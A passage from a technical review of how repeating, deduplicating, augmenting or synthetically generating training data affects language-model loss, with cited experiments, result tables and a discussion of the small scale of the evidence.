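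How widely a developer spreads the repeats also matters. In one set of runs, half of the training tokens came from a subset used twice, and in the runs paired with them, a third came from a smaller subset used four times. All other tokens were fresh, and both runs in a pair had the same number of distinct tokens and the same number of repeats. Concentrating the repeats raised the loss by an average of 0.004 bits per byte, a small effect that had the same sign in all 18 paired comparisons.

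Repeating only part of the data generally does less harm than the law for whole-corpus repetition predicts. That law overestimated the harm about fourfold when applied to the repeated subset and scaled by the subset's share of the training tokens. Doubling the share of tokens from repeated text roughly tripled the harm when z in the subset was fixed, while quadrupling z at a fixed share only doubled it. These results cover up to 32 uses of each repeated token. In other experiments with far more repeats, the harm was greatest at intermediate counts. No mixture of repeated and fresh text measurably outperformed fresh text alone, in contrast to Charton and Kempe's results on arithmetic.

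Repetition does more harm when the text is more predictable. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on 200 million tokens from each of seven sources. All seven runs improved for at least four epochs. By epoch 16, the loss on computer code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen at all. Across the sources, the loss tended to rise more where token frequencies were more uneven, with a correlation of −0.89 between the rise and the entropy of those frequencies. A single epoch limit for a mixed corpus can therefore be too high for code and too low for books.

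### Near-duplicates

The formulas all use the number of distinct tokens, but text can be more or less distinct. Muennighoff and colleagues started with a collection of about 178 billion tokens and removed every sample that had a 100-character overlap with another, which left only 21 billion. One pass over the original collection counts as fresh training in the experiments, although much of the text repeats at least a sentence or two from elsewhere.

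To check whether this affects their results, they trained models with 146 million parameters on 100 million tokens, either from the ordinary corpus or from a heavily deduplicated version. The best number of epochs was 59 in both cases. But a small random sample contains few of the duplicate pairs in a large corpus, because it rarely includes both members of a pair. The check therefore provides little evidence about the effect of duplicates in a run that uses the whole corpus.

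### Augmented copies

Data augmentation changes an example each time the model trains on it. The gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss over all altered versions of the training set. This average is still not the population loss, but many versions of a text are harder to memorise than one.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on a model with 150 million parameters and only 75 million tokens of web text, about a fortieth of the compute-optimal amount. Without augmentation, the validation loss reached its minimum at epoch 16 and then rose for the rest of the run. These are the lowest losses for several methods, all measured on ordinary text:

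| Change during training | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of the input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of the input tokens at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| Predict half of the sequences from right to left | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict a token up to five places ahead, usually the next one | 3.870 | 60 |
| Predict a token up to five places ahead, all equally often | 4.016 | 32 |

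The best combination used a low rate of random replacement, right-to-left prediction and more distant targets. It reached a loss of 3.805, lowering the perplexity from about 55 to 45. The last two rows of the table suggest that augmentation helps only if most of the training stays close to the original task. The unaugmented model used a weight decay of 0.033, a third of Lovelace and colleagues' usual setting, so stronger weight decay might have produced part of the same improvement.

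Chai and Xiong tried a milder change that kept the text intact but split each document into tokens slightly differently every time it appeared. This raised the loss by 0.010 bits per byte after four epochs but lowered it by 0.154 after 16. With little repetition, the variety helped the model less than training on unusual tokenisations hurt it.

Some data have exact symmetries, which make altered copies much closer to fresh samples. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms in the same way, so a rotated example is as valid as the original. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict these energies and forces on 34 million examples. When they trained a network without built-in symmetry for one epoch, the lowest loss attainable with computation C fell roughly as 0.93 · C^(−0.14).

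They then took 1% of the data and trained on it for 100 epochs, so the networks processed as many examples as before. Without augmentation, the loss followed a power law at first, then departed from it as the networks overfitted. With augmentation, it fell roughly as 0.96 · C^(−0.14), almost exactly the one-epoch law. At this scale, augmented versions of old molecules were about as useful as new molecules. An architecture with rotational symmetry built in also followed its one-epoch law on the repeated data, and its loss fell much faster with computation, with an exponent of about −0.40.

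### Model-generated text

A language model can also generate new training text. If the generator stays fixed, its outputs are independent draws from a distribution Q, and the one-pass theory applies in full. But the theory guarantees a low loss only on text from Q, which may differ from the distribution P that the developer cares about. The synthetic images of CIFAR-5m had this problem, since training on them gave worse results on real photographs.

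Generated text also cannot contain more information about P than the generator's training data and instructions do. If a developer trains the generator on the same fixed corpus, its output may be easier to learn from than another epoch on that corpus, but it does not replace new documents. A generator trained on a larger corpus can pass on some of what it learned there.

Qin and colleagues count each "derived" token, whether repeated or paraphrased, as a fraction of a fresh one, from zero (no value) to one (a perfect substitute). This puts generated text and extra epochs on the same scale. But because the fraction cannot be negative, the framework cannot account for text that makes the model worse. The same restriction prevents effective-data formulas from fitting heavily repeated runs.

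### Scale of the experiments

All of these measurements come from models much smaller than the leading systems of 2026:

| Language-model study | Largest model | Most distinct tokens in a repeated run | Most epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion parameters | tens of billions | 1,500 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 5 billion parameters, or 1.1 billion in the runs used for fitting | under 1 billion | 16 |
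| Chai and Xiong | 2 billion parameters | 25 billion | 64 |
| Chen and colleagues | 150 million parameters | 75 million | 100 |

The force-field networks were small enough to train on a single graphics processor. Only one language-model study, by Chen and colleagues, combined its largest model, largest dataset and largest number of epochs in a single run, and it used one small model and one small dataset throughout. Most of the evidence on heavy repetition therefore comes from small datasets. Extrapolation is risky even within this range. Chai and Xiong fitted a formula to datasets of at least a billion tokens and applied it to datasets 5 to 20 times smaller. In all four cases tested, it wrongly predicted that 12 epochs would be better than one, when they were actually worse.

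Most of the conclusions also concern the loss on new text, which doesn't fully determine how well a model performs on practical tasks. In very long runs on 100 million distinct tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues found that the loss rose at 200 epochs and then fell with further training. Neither the effective-data formula nor the additive penalties can represent this pattern.
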